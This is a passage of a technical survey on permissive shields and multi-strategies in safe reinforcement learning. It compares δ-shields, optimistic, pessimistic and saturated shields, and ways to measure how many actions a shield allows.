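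Randomisation helped in some models but not in others. In an Android model with 481 states, the optimal deterministic multi-strategy had a penalty of 19.13, and the best randomised one that the solver found had a penalty of 9.12. The solver reached its five-minute limit, so the true optimum may be lower. With M = 100, 200 and 300, the penalties were 12.27, 9.12 and 17.18. The optimum for M = 300 cannot be worse than for M = 100, because every multiple of 1/100 is also a multiple of 1/300, so the penalty was higher only because the solver had not finished searching the larger problem. In the smaller investor model, randomisation made no difference within the time limit.

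### Later programs for MDPs

The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard the integer program is to solve. Chen and Parker (2021), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, extended the program to MDPs with several objectives, such as travelling a short distance and avoiding fire. Their solver took 44 seconds for a drone model with 113,901 states, but failed to solve a team-formation model with 12,475 states within an hour. The drone model has only 5,996 more actions than states, so most of its states have only one action, which leaves few choices to optimize.

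In this version, people state how much each objective matters as a range of weights, such as 0.2 to 0.7. The range determines a lower and an upper bound for each objective, and every compliant strategy must stay within those bounds. Wider ranges generally led to multi-strategies with more choices.

Chen and Parker define the penalty as the number of blocked actions in states that a run can still reach. Their integer program also blocks and counts every action in any state that no allowed action leads to. Blocking entry to a large region therefore adds little to the penalty as defined but much to the program's total. The program's total is more useful for a learner that might find high rewards in that region.

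They also asked 100 people to compare single strategies with multi-strategies for a robot on a map. Participants found the multi-strategies more informative in 71% of comparisons but did not significantly prefer them overall.

Transition probabilities are rarely known exactly in practice. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) therefore gives each probability as an interval and requires the multi-strategy to be sound for all values in the intervals. It maximises the number of allowed actions, which is equivalent to minimising the static penalty when all weights are 1.

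In their example, a robot must reach a goal with probability at least 0.65. It can take a fast action that reaches the goal with probability 0.78, or a safer action that it must use twice. If every probability may be off by 0.1, the multi-strategy can allow only the fast action. If every probability may be off by only 0.05, it can allow both. Knowing the probabilities more precisely therefore gives the robot more freedom under the same requirement.

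The first version of their program has a separate constraint for every extreme combination of probabilities, and these can grow exponentially in number with the number of possible next states. The second version uses linear programming duality to avoid listing them. This reduced the time for an aircraft model with 640 states from 145 seconds to 4, but the second version was slower for models in which each action has few outcomes. Neither version needs ranks, because Huynh and colleagues assume that preprocessing has removed every group of states outside the target where a run could stay forever.

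Their results also show that running time depends heavily on the number of real choices. The first version of the program took 3.2 seconds for a model with 113,036 states and only 88 more actions than states, but 43 minutes for a vehicle model with 567 states and 1,543 actions. On the larger model, PRISM, a standard verification tool, took 468 seconds to find a single strategy.

### Permissions that depend on the history

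Memoryless multi-strategies must allow the same actions on every visit to a state, or draw them from the same distribution. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. It gives each state s a risk budget x(s) between 0 and 1, which is an upper bound on the probability of leaving a safe region from s. The agent may choose its actions in any way, with or without memory, as long as the expected budget after each decision is no higher than the current budget. The same must hold for every move the environment can make.

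In the paper's example, a robot starts at one of two locations with equal probability. At either location, it can take a safe path to a factory or a risky one on which it gets stuck with probability 0.5. The robot must avoid getting stuck with probability at least 0.75, so the total risk budget is 0.25. If both locations have a budget of 0.25, the robot may take the risky path with probability up to 0.5 at each. This probability may depend on anything that has happened so far.

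Finding such budgets requires only linear programming, with no integer variables, because the permissions are limits on probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. It therefore takes polynomial time, given a starting strategy and safe region. For parity objectives, Baier and colleagues combine the budgets with templates from *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games*, which ensure progress while the run stays in the safe region.

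The drawback is that the budgets divide the risk between states in advance. A robot that always takes the risky path from the first location and never from the second also has a total risk of 0.25, but it violates the equal budgets. It would need budgets of 0.5 and 0.

To choose between budgets, Baier and colleagues give each controller state a permissiveness score ε between 0 and 1. It is the largest ε for which

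x(s) ≥ Σ_t P(s, a)(t) · x(t) − (1 − ε)

holds for every action a in s. A score of 1 means that the agent may take any action with any probability. The linear program maximises the sum of the scores.

A score can be positive even when the agent has no choice. With a budget of 0, a starting location still has a score of 0.5, although the robot can never take the risky path. The total score is also the same whether the two locations share the risk equally or one takes all of it. Budgets of 0.25 each give two scores of 0.75, and budgets of 0.5 and 0 give scores of 1 and 0.5, so the sum is 1.5 in both cases. A designer who knows in which states flexibility matters can maximise the scores of only those states.

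### Partially observable models

A robot often cannot determine its exact state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by giving the agent only an observation, which several states may share. A multi-strategy for the underlying MDP is then of little use, because the agent cannot identify which state's permissions apply.

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, consider controllers that have a fixed amount of memory and choose their actions at random. They treat every unknown probability in the controller as a parameter. A permissive controller is a set of parameter values that all satisfy the requirement. For example, it might let a robot turn left with any probability between 0.2 and 0.4 after a certain observation. Existing tools for parametric Markov chains can check whether all values in a region are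 safe.

Junges and colleagues suggest finding candidate regions by sampling good controllers, but leave dedicated methods to future work. Even finding a single memoryless controller is NP-hard, at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, and in PSPACE. Dräger and colleagues proved the same bounds for randomised multi-strategies in fully observable models.

The problem is simpler if the agent must reach its goal and avoid bad states with probability 1. The exact probabilities then don't matter, only the belief support, which is the set of states the agent could be in. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) describes a shield that allows an action only if every belief support that could follow lies in a winning region. The shielded agent may use any kind of memory.

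Such a shield prevents the agent from entering a hopeless situation, but it cannot make the agent progress towards its goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) therefore adds a fairness condition, which an agent meets if, for example, it takes every allowed action with positive probability. Every fair agent that obeys the shield reaches the goal with probability 1. However, the shield cannot allow a small risk to give the agent more freedom, and a model with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports.

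## Permissiveness of shields that bound the probability of harm

A classical shield can block most actions in a random environment. In windy air, for example, it keeps a drone out of any cell where a series of gusts could make it crash, however unlikely that series is. If a crash is possible whatever the drone does, perhaps because a sensor can always fail, no action passes the shield's test. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that without a time limit, an event with even a tiny probability at every step will eventually happen with probability one. Designers therefore often bound the probability of harm only within a fixed number of steps, such as the expected battery life.

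A bound on the probability of harm is harder to enforce than absolute safety because it covers everything the agent might do, including what it would have done if random events had turned out differently. The integer program of Dräger and colleagues selects all permissions jointly in advance. The shields in this section check the agent's choices one at a time, and it is difficult to make these separate checks keep the total probability of harm within the bound.

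### δ-shields

The best-known relaxation of classical shields comes from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. For each action a in the current state, let val(a) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent can still achieve after taking a. Let opt be the smallest of these values. For a parameter δ between 0 and 1, the δ-shield allows a if

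δ · val(a) ≤ opt.

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. Because the shield compares each action with the safest one available, it always allows at least one. By contrast, a fixed limit of 0.1 on risk would block every action in a state where the safest has a risk of 0.3.

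The rule also takes little computation to apply, because each state can be handled separately. An operator can change δ while the system runs, and Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering it when the agent stops making progress and restoring it afterwards. They computed shields for Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps, on a safety model of about 10¹² states, whereas the full game with its rewards has about 10⁵⁰ states.

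Because the shield uses a ratio, it allows larger increases in risk when the safest action is itself risky. If the safest action carries no risk, opt is 0, and the shield blocks every action with any risk unless δ is 0. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, δ = 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 0.8. In their experiments, Heck and colleagues therefore also use an additive δ-shield, which limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

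Neither version guarantees an overall bound, because val(a) assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after taking a. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may lead to harm with high probability. They also consider assuming the worst possible behaviour after a, which would guarantee a bound but could leave some states with no allowed action.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows how risks accumulate. The agent passes through three states in a row. In each of the first two, it can choose between a cautious action and a risky one that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. In the last state, its only action carries the same risk. The total risk must be at most 0.2. Choosing the risky action once gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is acceptable, but choosing it twice gives 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is too high.

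In each of the first two states, the cautious action has a value of 0.1 and the risky one 0.19. The δ-shield therefore allows both risky actions if δ is at most about 0.53, and neither if δ is higher. It cannot allow exactly one of them, even though doing so would keep the probability of harm within the bound.

The Pac-Man results show the same limitation. In a small maze with one ghost, a shielded learner won 84% of its games during training, compared with 4% without a shield. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it won only 7%, because a shield with a ten-step lookahead could not keep the ghosts from encircling the learner.

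### Whether past risks should count

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that a shield should judge each action without regard to the past. In its thought experiment, the probability of harm within four steps must be at most 0.1, and a policy meets this bound if it takes a risky action B at most once. When the agent reaches the second state, the shield could allow B, allow it only if the agent has not taken it before, or forbid it. The survey argues for allowing B, because the agent could still have met the bound by avoiding B from then on. It objects that a shield that took the past into account would block actions because of risks the agent has already survived.

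That objection is reasonable if the designer only cares about future danger. But a bound on the probability of harm per run also covers the runs that the agent did not survive. According to the survey itself, its preferred shield allows B at every step, so the agent may exceed the bound. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves out past risk to keep the computation tractable, and accepts that the agent may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

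### Shields as policy transformers

To find out which guarantees are possible, Heck and colleagues define shields more generally. At each step, the agent proposes a choice, which is a probability distribution over actions. A shield takes the history and the proposed choice and returns the choice the system carries out. The history must contain the earlier distributions as well as the actions drawn from them, because a policy that takes a harmful action with probability 0.5 uses up part of the bound even in runs where the drawn action is harmless.

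Applying a shield at every step turns any policy π into another policy T(π). The shield's allowed policy set contains the policies that it leaves unchanged, those with T(π) = π. A policy is safe if it meets the bound ν on the probability of harm. The ideal shield would have two properties:

- Strong safety: T(π) is safe for every policy π.
- Strong permissiveness: every safe policy is in the allowed policy set.

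These correspond to the correctness and minimum interference of Alshiekh and colleagues, and a classical shield has both when ν = 0.

A shield's decision depends only on the current history and choice, so a shield that allows two policies must also allow any policy that agrees with one or the other along every history. This property, which Heck and colleagues call history mixing, makes the ideal impossible for larger bounds.

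### The impossibility proof

The proof uses an MDP with five states. From the start state, the agent moves at random to a left or a right state, with probability 0.5 each. In either state, it can take a harmless action, which leads to a good state, or a harmful one, which leads to a bad state. The bound is ν = 0.5.

| Action in the left state | Action in the right state | Probability of harm | Safe? |
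|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| harmful | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | harmful | 0.5 | yes |
| harmful | harmful | 1 | no |

No shield can have both strong safety and strong permissiveness, as the policy in the last row shows. If a shield changes this policy's harmful choice in the left state, it makes the same change to the policy in the second row, because the history and the proposed choice are identical. The policy in the second row is safe, so the shield lacks strong permissiveness. If the shield leaves the harmful choice in the left state alone, it must change the one in the right state to achieve strong safety. But then it also changes the policy in the third row, which is safe too, so it still lacks strong permissiveness.

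The same argument works for any bound ν strictly between 0 and 1. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The agent reaches each of the two states with probability x, and goes straight to a bad state with probability ν − x. One harmful action then brings the total risk to ν, and two bring it to ν + x.

Jansen and colleagues remarked in 2020 that there is no notion of a maximally permissive policy for probabilistic guarantees. The obstacle differs from the one Bernet and colleagues found in parity games, which came from infinite plays. Here every run ends after two steps. A longer memory would not help, because a record of the current run does not show what the agent would have done on the other branch.

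### Letting the agent declare its plans

A shield can avoid the dilemma if the agent provides the missing information. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) pairs every state with a safety level q, the highest probability of harm that the agent may still incur from there. Along with its action, the agent chooses a level for each possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, must be at most q, and no level may be below the lowest probability of harm achievable from its state.

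In the five-state example, the agent starts with a level of 0.5. To keep the harmful action in the left state, it declares a level of 1 there and 0 in the right state, which average to 0.5. To keep the harmful action in the right state instead, it swaps the two levels. The shield can accept either declaration. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the shields in the theorem receive no such declarations. However, the agent has to learn how to divide its risk as well as how to act.

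The risk budgets of Baier and colleagues in the previous section serve a similar purpose, but the designer fixes them in advance for each state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) carries a budget along the history when the transition probabilities are uncertain, and *ProSh* (2025) uses one for the expected discounted cost. *RECREG* (2026) instead sets a risk budget εₜ for each time step t. If these budgets add up to at most ε and the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the shielded policy stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

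### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Without declarations, a shield must rely on an assumption about the branches the current run did not take. Heck and colleagues define one shield for the best case and one for the worst.

Let V_min(s) and V_max(s) be the lowest and highest probabilities of harm that any policy can produce from state s. Let Q_min(s, d) be the probability of harm if the agent makes choice d in s and then behaves as safely as possible, and let Q_max(s, d) be the probability if it then behaves as dangerously as possible. For a history h through the states s₀, …, sₜ with choices d₁, …, dₜ₊₁, the last of which is the current proposal, the incurred risk and incurred safety are

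irisk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · [Q_min(sₖ, dₖ₊₁) − V_min(sₖ)],

isafety = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · [V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ₊₁)],

where k runs from 0 to t and Pr(hₖ) is the probability that these choices lead along the observed path up to step k. Incurred risk measures how much danger the agent has added to the safest possible behaviour. Incurred safety measures how much danger it has removed from the worst possible behaviour.

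The optimistic shield allows a choice if irisk ≤ ν − V_min(s₀). The pessimistic shield allows it if isafety ≥ V_max(s₀) − ν. When either shield rejects a choice, it keeps only the safest actions and rescales their probabilities.

In the three-state example, V_min(s₀) is 0.1, V_max(s₀) is 0.271 and the bound is 0.2. Suppose the agent begins by choosing the risky and the cautious action with probability 0.5 each.

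- Optimistic: if the agent is cautious from then on, the probability of harm is 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, which is below the limit of 0.1, so the shield allows the choice.
- Pessimistic: if the agent takes every later risk, the probability of harm is 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.2305. The incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405, which is below the required 0.071, so the shield rejects the choice.

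The optimistic shield's decision is too permissive if the agent then always takes the risky action in the second state. This action adds 0.0405 to the incurred risk in runs where the first action was risky, and 0.045 in runs where it was cautious. The totals are 0.0855 and 0.09, both below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. Yet the policy's overall probability of harm is 0.2305, above the bound.

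The pessimistic shield replaces the mixed choice with the cautious action. This brings the incurred safety to 0.081, which is enough for the shield to allow the risky action in the second state. The shield would also have allowed the agent to take the risky action in the first state with probability up to about 0.12.

Each shield fully provides either safety or permissiveness, and a weaker form of the other. The optimistic shield allows every safe policy, because the incurred risk along one path can never exceed the total risk the policy adds. For safety, it guarantees only that the choices it lets through along any single path could belong to some safe policy. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, and it changes a choice only if the choices so far could belong to an unsafe policy.

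A δ-shield lacks even these weaker properties. If one action is harmless and another has a risk equal to the bound ν, every policy is safe, but a multiplicative δ-shield blocks the second action unless δ is 0. If instead the safest action has a risk of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and δ is 0.25, the shield allows an action with a risk of 0.2, even though that action alone breaks the bound.

The weaker properties can guarantee very little when chance creates many branches. In a version of the five-state example with 100 equally likely branches, each branch has one harmful action. With a bound of 0.01, each harmful action adds 0.01 to the incurred risk on its own branch, so the optimistic shield allows all of them and the agent can cause harm with probability 1. With a bound of 0.99, a shield could allow 99 of the harmful actions without exceeding the bound, but the pessimistic shield blocks all 100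 because on each branch it calculates the risk as if the agent will do harm on the other 99.

(The name "optimistic shield" has another meaning in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where it refers to a shield that assumes the most favourable transition probabilities compatible with its estimates.)

### Saturated shields

No safe shield can allow every safe policy, so Heck and colleagues look for saturated shields, which are safe shields whose set of allowed policies cannot grow without the shield becoming unsafe.

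The five-state example has infinitely many. For any p between 0 and 1, a saturated shield can let the agent take the harmful action with probability at most p in the left state and at most 1 − p in the right state. The highest possible risk is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, exactly the bound. (The paper's formula puts the second limit on the harmless action. This must be a slip, because the agent could then always take the harmful action in the right state, and the total risk could exceed 0.5.)

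These shields cannot be ranked by inclusion, because raising one limit lowers the other, but they can differ greatly for a particular agent. With p = 1, a deterministic agent may take the harmful action in the left state. With p = 0.5, it may take neither harmful action, because it would take the action with probability 1, which is more than the shield allows. Although this shield is saturated, it gives such an agent no more freedom than a classical shield does.

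A saturated shield always exists, even in models with infinite runs. The proof takes a chain of safe shields, each allowing everything the previous one allows, and shows that their union is also safe. If the union allowed an unsafe policy, that policy would exceed the bound within some finite number of steps. Only finitely many choices can occur in those steps, so some shield in the chain would allow them all and be unsafe itself. The corresponding argument fails for the L, M, R game because a loss can't be identified after any finite number of steps.

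For general MDPs, the proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm. In models without cycles, linear programming can find a saturated shield.

### The lattice of shields

Heck and colleagues order shields by their allowed policy sets, much as Bernet and colleagues order multi-strategies by their plays. For this ordering, they consider only shields that replace rejected choices in the standard way, by rescaling to the safest actions. The allowed policy set determines each such shield, and these shields form a lattice, meaning that any two have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The upper bound allows a choice if at least one of the two shields does, and the lower bound allows it if both do.

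The classical shield, which allows only the safest actions, is at the bottom of the lattice, and the shield that allows everything is at the top. The saturated shields are the maximal safe shields. The optimistic shield is their least upper bound, so it allows every choice that at least one saturated shield allows. The pessimistic shield allows only choices that all saturated shields allow. The conjecture that it allows all of those choices is still open.

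Combining two safe shields can produce an unsafe one. In the five-state example, one safe shield allows the harmful action on the left and another allows it on the right, but their upper bound allows both.

### Building shields from observed choices

The infinitely many saturated shields differ in which choices they leave open, so Heck and colleagues let the agent's own behaviour decide. Their offline method takes a log of histories and the choices that the agent made after them. It starts with the classical shield and goes through the log one entry at a time:

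1. It adds permission for the logged choice, and for the earlier choices that lead to it.
2. It computes the highest probability of harm that any policy could now cause, assuming the safest actions wherever the shield has no added permission.
3. If this probability is at most ν, it keeps the new permission. Otherwise, it discards it.

The shield is safe at every stage. At the end, it makes the same decisions on all the logged choices as some saturated shield, so also allowing any choice it rejected would break the bound. The safety check takes time polynomial in the size of the log, whereas finding a multi-strategy with the lowest penalty is NP-hard.

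Which actions the shield allows depends on the order of the log. In the five-state example, the shield keeps whichever of the two harmful actions comes first and rejects the other. If a log begins with an untrained agent's clumsy behaviour, the shield could therefore use up the allowed probability of harm on choices that are useless later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early choices with another shield.

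The online method needs no log. It begins with the classical shield, records the agent's proposals during an episode, and uses them to extend the shield before the next. The shield may therefore block an agent's choice the first time and allow it in later episodes.

Updating the shield at every step would make the method unsafe, although a harmless choice would not have to wait for the next episode to affect the shield. An agent that always prefers harm would reach the left state in half of its runs and the right state in the other half. In either state, the shield would then permit the harmful action because doing so would stay within the bound. Every update would pass the safety check, but the agent would cause harm in every run.

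A permission that depends on the full history applies only to that history, which the agent may never meet again. Heck and colleagues therefore also build memoryless shields, whose permissions apply whenever the agent is in a given state. These shields learn faster from a small log, but each permission must be safe after every possible history. In the three-state example, a memoryless shield cannot always allow both risky actions, but a shield with memory can allow the second whenever the agent has skipped the first.

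### Experiments

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models: a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management system that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone-delivery grids. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. They tested each model with three bounds and three agents: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. They built the offline shields from a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

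For each combination, they measured the shielded agent's probability of reaching a bad state and the share of its choices that the shield allowed, both over the first 50 steps. The results for the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid, with a bound of 0.2, were:

| Shield | Probability of harm | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 1 |
| Classical | 0 | 0.207 |
| Multiplicative δ-shield | 0 | 0.207 |
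| Pessimistic | 0 | 0.207 |
| Memoryless | 0.054 | 0.239 |
| Online | 0.160 | 0.538 |
| Offline | 0.200 | 0.656 |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.240 | 1 |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 1 |

Among the shields that kept the agent within the bound, the offline one allowed about three times as many choices as the classical one, and the online one allowed nearly as many as the offline one. The additive δ-shield and the optimistic shield never intervened, so the agent exceeded the bound just as it did without a shield. With the stricter bounds of 0.01 and 0.05, the additive δ-shield allowed only 21.1% of choices. In many of the models, it behaved either almost like a classical shield or like no shield.

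The multiplicative δ-shield matched the classical shield in every test. This follows from its definition, since every benchmark has a policy with no risk. The pessimistic shield also allowed practically nothing more than the classical one. The optimistic shield sometimes failed badly to keep the risk within the bound. In the corridor, the random agent reached the pit with probability about 0.73, although the bound was 0.05.

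Even the offline shield blocked about a third of the greedy drone's choices, although the unshielded agent exceeded the bound only slightly. One likely reason is that replacing a choice takes the agent into histories missing from the log, where the shield allows only the safest actions.

This lack of data also helps explain why simpler shields did better in some cases. Each entry in the next table gives the share of choices allowed, with the probability of harm in brackets. The bound is 0.2 in every row.

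| Model and agent | Additive δ-shield | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone grid, timid | 1 (0.014) | 0.855 (0.011) | 0.640 (0.001) |
| Small drone grid, random | 0.839 (0.052) | 0.722 (0) | 0.812 (0.027) |
| Large drone grid, greedy | 0.915 (0.139) | 0.743 (0.200) | 0.160 (0) |
| Power management, random | 1 (0.131) | 0.841 (0.006) | 1 (0.131) |

The timid drone stays well within the bound without any shield, yet the offline shield blocks 14.5% of its choices. On the large drone grid, the additive δ-shield did better than the offline shield on both measures. It stayed within the bound there, but could not guarantee this in advance.

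Memoryless shields did best where the agent rarely repeats a history. On the small drone grid, the offline shield allowed 72.2% of the random agent's choices at all three bounds, the same as the classical shield, while the memoryless shield allowed 81.2% at the loosest bound. Memory was far more useful in the corridor, where, with a bound of 0.1, the offline shield allowed 20.2% of the greedy agent's choices and the memoryless shield allowed 2%.

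The share of an agent's choices that a shield allows is not comparable between agents, because each agent proposes different choices. On the small drone grid, the same classical shield allowed 20.7% of the greedy agent's choices, 55.4% of the timid agent's and 72.2% of the random agent's.

The constructed shields needed more computation but remained practical. On the small drone grid, the online shield answered about 700 queries per second, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield, and no shield used more than 500 MB of additional memory. The online shield slowed from about 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final share of allowed choices after 40,000 steps of data, though not for the greedy agent on the small drone grid.

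The main comparison does not include the agents' rewards. The offline shield let the greedy drone make three times as many of its own choices as the classical shield did, but the results do not show how many more packages the drone delivered.

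## Counts and ratios of allowed actions

In their experiments, Heck and colleagues measured the share of choices that a shield leaves unchanged. Most measures of this kind require only counting. Papers that evaluate shields often report them because they are easy to compute and need no weights, but they can be badly misleading, as a small example shows.

An agent starts in a hall and can go left or right. The left room offers four actions, each worth a reward of 1. The right room also offers four, worth 10, 0, 0 and 0. The episode ends after one action in either room. Shield A blocks only the move to the right. Shield B allows both moves but only one action in each room, which in the right room is the action worth 10. Inclusion cannot rank the two shields, because A allows paths on the left that B blocks, and B allows a path on the right that A blocks.

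### Counts over the whole model

Let Act(s) be the set of actions available in state s, and σ(s) the set that the shield allows there. Vertical bars stand for the number of elements in a set. The simplest measure is the share of allowed state-action pairs:

Σ_s |σ(s)| / Σ_s |Act(s)|.

Shield A allows 9 of the 10 pairs, and B allows 4. If every action has weight 1, the static penalty equals the number of blocked pairs, so the share of allowed pairs ranks the shields of a given model the same way the static penalty does.

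Four of A's nine allowed pairs lie in the right room, which the agent can never enter. Restricting both sums to the states the agent can reach under the shield removes these four. Shield A then has 5 allowed pairs out of 6, and B still has 4 out of 10.

The reachable share also has a flaw: it can rise when the shield allows less, because the shield determines which states count. Suppose one branch of a fork contains 100 harmless pairs, and the other contains 100 pairs of which the shield must block 50. If the shield allows both branches, the share is 152/202, or about 75%, counting the two actions at the fork. Blocking the second branch raises the share to 101/102, or about 99%, although the agent can no longer reach about half of the model.

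Another measure is the number of deterministic memoryless policies that comply with the shield. This number is a product over the states, and its logarithm is a sum:

N = Π_s |σ(s)|, log₂ N = Σ_s log₂ |σ(s)|.

Shield A has 1 · 4 · 4 = 16 compliant policies, and B has 2 · 1 · 1 = 2. The logarithm of this count is more practical for large models, since 100 states with two allowed actions each give about 10³⁰ policies. Unlike penalties, it also reflects how many actions remain. Going from two allowed actions to one lowers it by one bit, while going from six to five lowers it by only about 0.26 bits. However, the product also includes unreachable states. A's 16 policies produce only four different behaviours, because some differ only in their choices in the right room, which is unreachable under A.

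### Counts along a run

The remaining measures depend on where the agent goes. Let d(s) be the share of its steps that the shielded agent spends in state s. The visit-weighted share of allowed actions is

Σ_s d(s) · |σ(s)| / |Act(s)|.

This still counts actions that the agent would never choose. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent proposes action a in state s, the share of its proposals that the shield leaves unchanged is

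Σ_s d(s) · Σ π(a|s) for a in σ(s).

The two shares are equal when the agent proposes each available action with equal probability. Many papers report one minus the unchanged share, which they call the intervention rate.

The entropy of the allowed paths measures how many ways of acting remain over a whole run. For an agent that picks uniformly among the allowed actions, the entropy of its choices is the expected value of

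log₂ |σ(s₀)| + log₂ |σ(s₁)| + log₂ |σ(s₂)| + …

In the two-room example, this is 2 bits for A, which allows four equally likely paths, and 1 bit for B, which allows two. The formula leaves out branching from chance or an opponent, so it avoids the problem with counting plays. For runs that never end, the average per step replaces the sum.

Entropy can distinguish between shields that allow the same share of state-action pairs. Suppose a controller chooses "open" or "close" for a valve at every step. One shield forbids choosing "close" twice in a row, and another allows "close" only at odd-numbered steps. The first is more permissive because it allows every sequence that the second allows, and others. In a model whose states record the last action and whether the step is odd or even, each shield blocks 2 of the 8 state-action pairs. The entropy is 2/3 of a bit per step for the first shield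 and 1/2 for the second.

### The two shields compared

The table gives the measures for the two-room example, with a weight of 1 for every action. The dynamic penalty is the largest total of blocked actions that the agent can encounter in a run.

| Measure | No shield | Shield A | Shield B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed pairs | 10/10 | 9/10 | 4/10 |
| Reachable allowed pairs | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Static penalty | 0 | 1 | 6 |
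| Dynamic penalty | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Compliant deterministic policies | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| Allowed paths | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Entropy of choices | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Unchanged share, uniformly random agent | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Unchanged share, agent that seeks the 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best return | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that uniform exploration finds the 10 in an episode | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |

A scores better than B on every count and both penalties, yet the best return under A is a tenth of the best return under B. An agent that explores at random behind B is four times as likely to find the return of 10 as an agent without a shield, because B removes the three worthless alternatives. The counts include each of the four equivalent actions on the left separately and give no extra weight to the only action that leads to the 10.

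Weights could correct the ranking. If blocking the move to the right had a weight of 10, the static penalties would be 10 for A and 6 for B. But to choose that weight, the designer would have to know in advance that something valuable lies on the right, which is what the learner is supposed to find out.

Which shield has the higher unchanged share depends on the agent. Under A, a uniformly random agent keeps half of its choices in the hall and all of them in the left room, for an average of 0.75. Under B, it keeps all of its choices in the hall and a quarter of them in the rooms, for an average of 0.625. An agent that seeks the 10 loses its first choice under A and keeps its second, whereas B never interferes with it.

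If all ten actions are harmless, a designer can allow all of them. For ordinary safety, the most permissive shield also has the most allowed pairs, compliant policies and allowed paths. A designer needs to compare counts when no such shield exists, as with bounds on the probability of harm, or when one exists but the agents cannot use it.

### Shields for agents that cannot communicate

A shield for several agents normally restricts them to safe joint actions, each consisting of one action per agent. If the agents cannot communicate, each needs its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of actions from these lists must be safe. Separate shields may therefore permit less than a shared one, as Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling note in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). Suppose two robots stand on either side of a free cell, and each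 can enter it or wait. Three of the four joint actions are safe, since the robots collide only if both enter. Separate lists can permit at most two of these, by letting one robot choose and making the other wait. The count is two whichever robot gets to choose, so it cannot be used to decide which robot should have priority.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) presents an algorithm that splits a centralised shield into one for each agent. In each state, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action, then tries adding actions for each agent in turn. It keeps an addition only if every new joint action is safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state without seeing what the others did. The result depends on the starting action and the order in which the algorithm tries the additions.

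The freedom lost by decentralising a shield can be measured by averaging the number of allowed joint actions over the states of each shield. With two agents and five actions each, the maximum is 25, while a trivial solution that fixes one joint action in advance for every state would allow 1. In a gridworld where the agents must not collide, the centralised shield allowed 23.30 joint actions on average and the decentralised one 22.07. In a second task, where two particles with momentum had to avoid collisions and stay close to each other, the centralised shield averaged 21.67 and the decentralised one 20.81.

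Melcer and colleagues then trained agents behind both kinds of shield. The table gives a selection of the average returns with their standard errors.

| Task | Centralised shield | Decentralised shield |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld "ISR", fixed start | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 |
| Gridworld "SUNY", fixed start | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| Gridworld "SUNY", random start | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 |
| Gridworld "Pentagon", random start | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 |
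| Particles, positions and velocities visible | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 |
| Particles, only positions visible | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 1.4 |

(Both particle rows use random starting conditions.)

The gridworld shields depend only on the agents' relative positions, so the same centralised and decentralised shields were used on all four maps. Their counts of allowed joint actions differed by 1.23 on every map, while the difference in return ranged from 8.1 in favour of the centralised shield to 3.3 in favour of the decentralised one. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield is consistently better in the gridworlds. In the particle task, when the agents could see only positions, the shield that allowed fewer actions led to clearly higher returns.

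An average over states can also hide where the restrictions are. The decentralised gridworld shields are stricter mainly when the agents are close together and most need to manoeuvre. If a tenth of the states accounted for the whole difference, the decentralised shield would block about 12 more joint actions in each.

### One shield, many intervention rates

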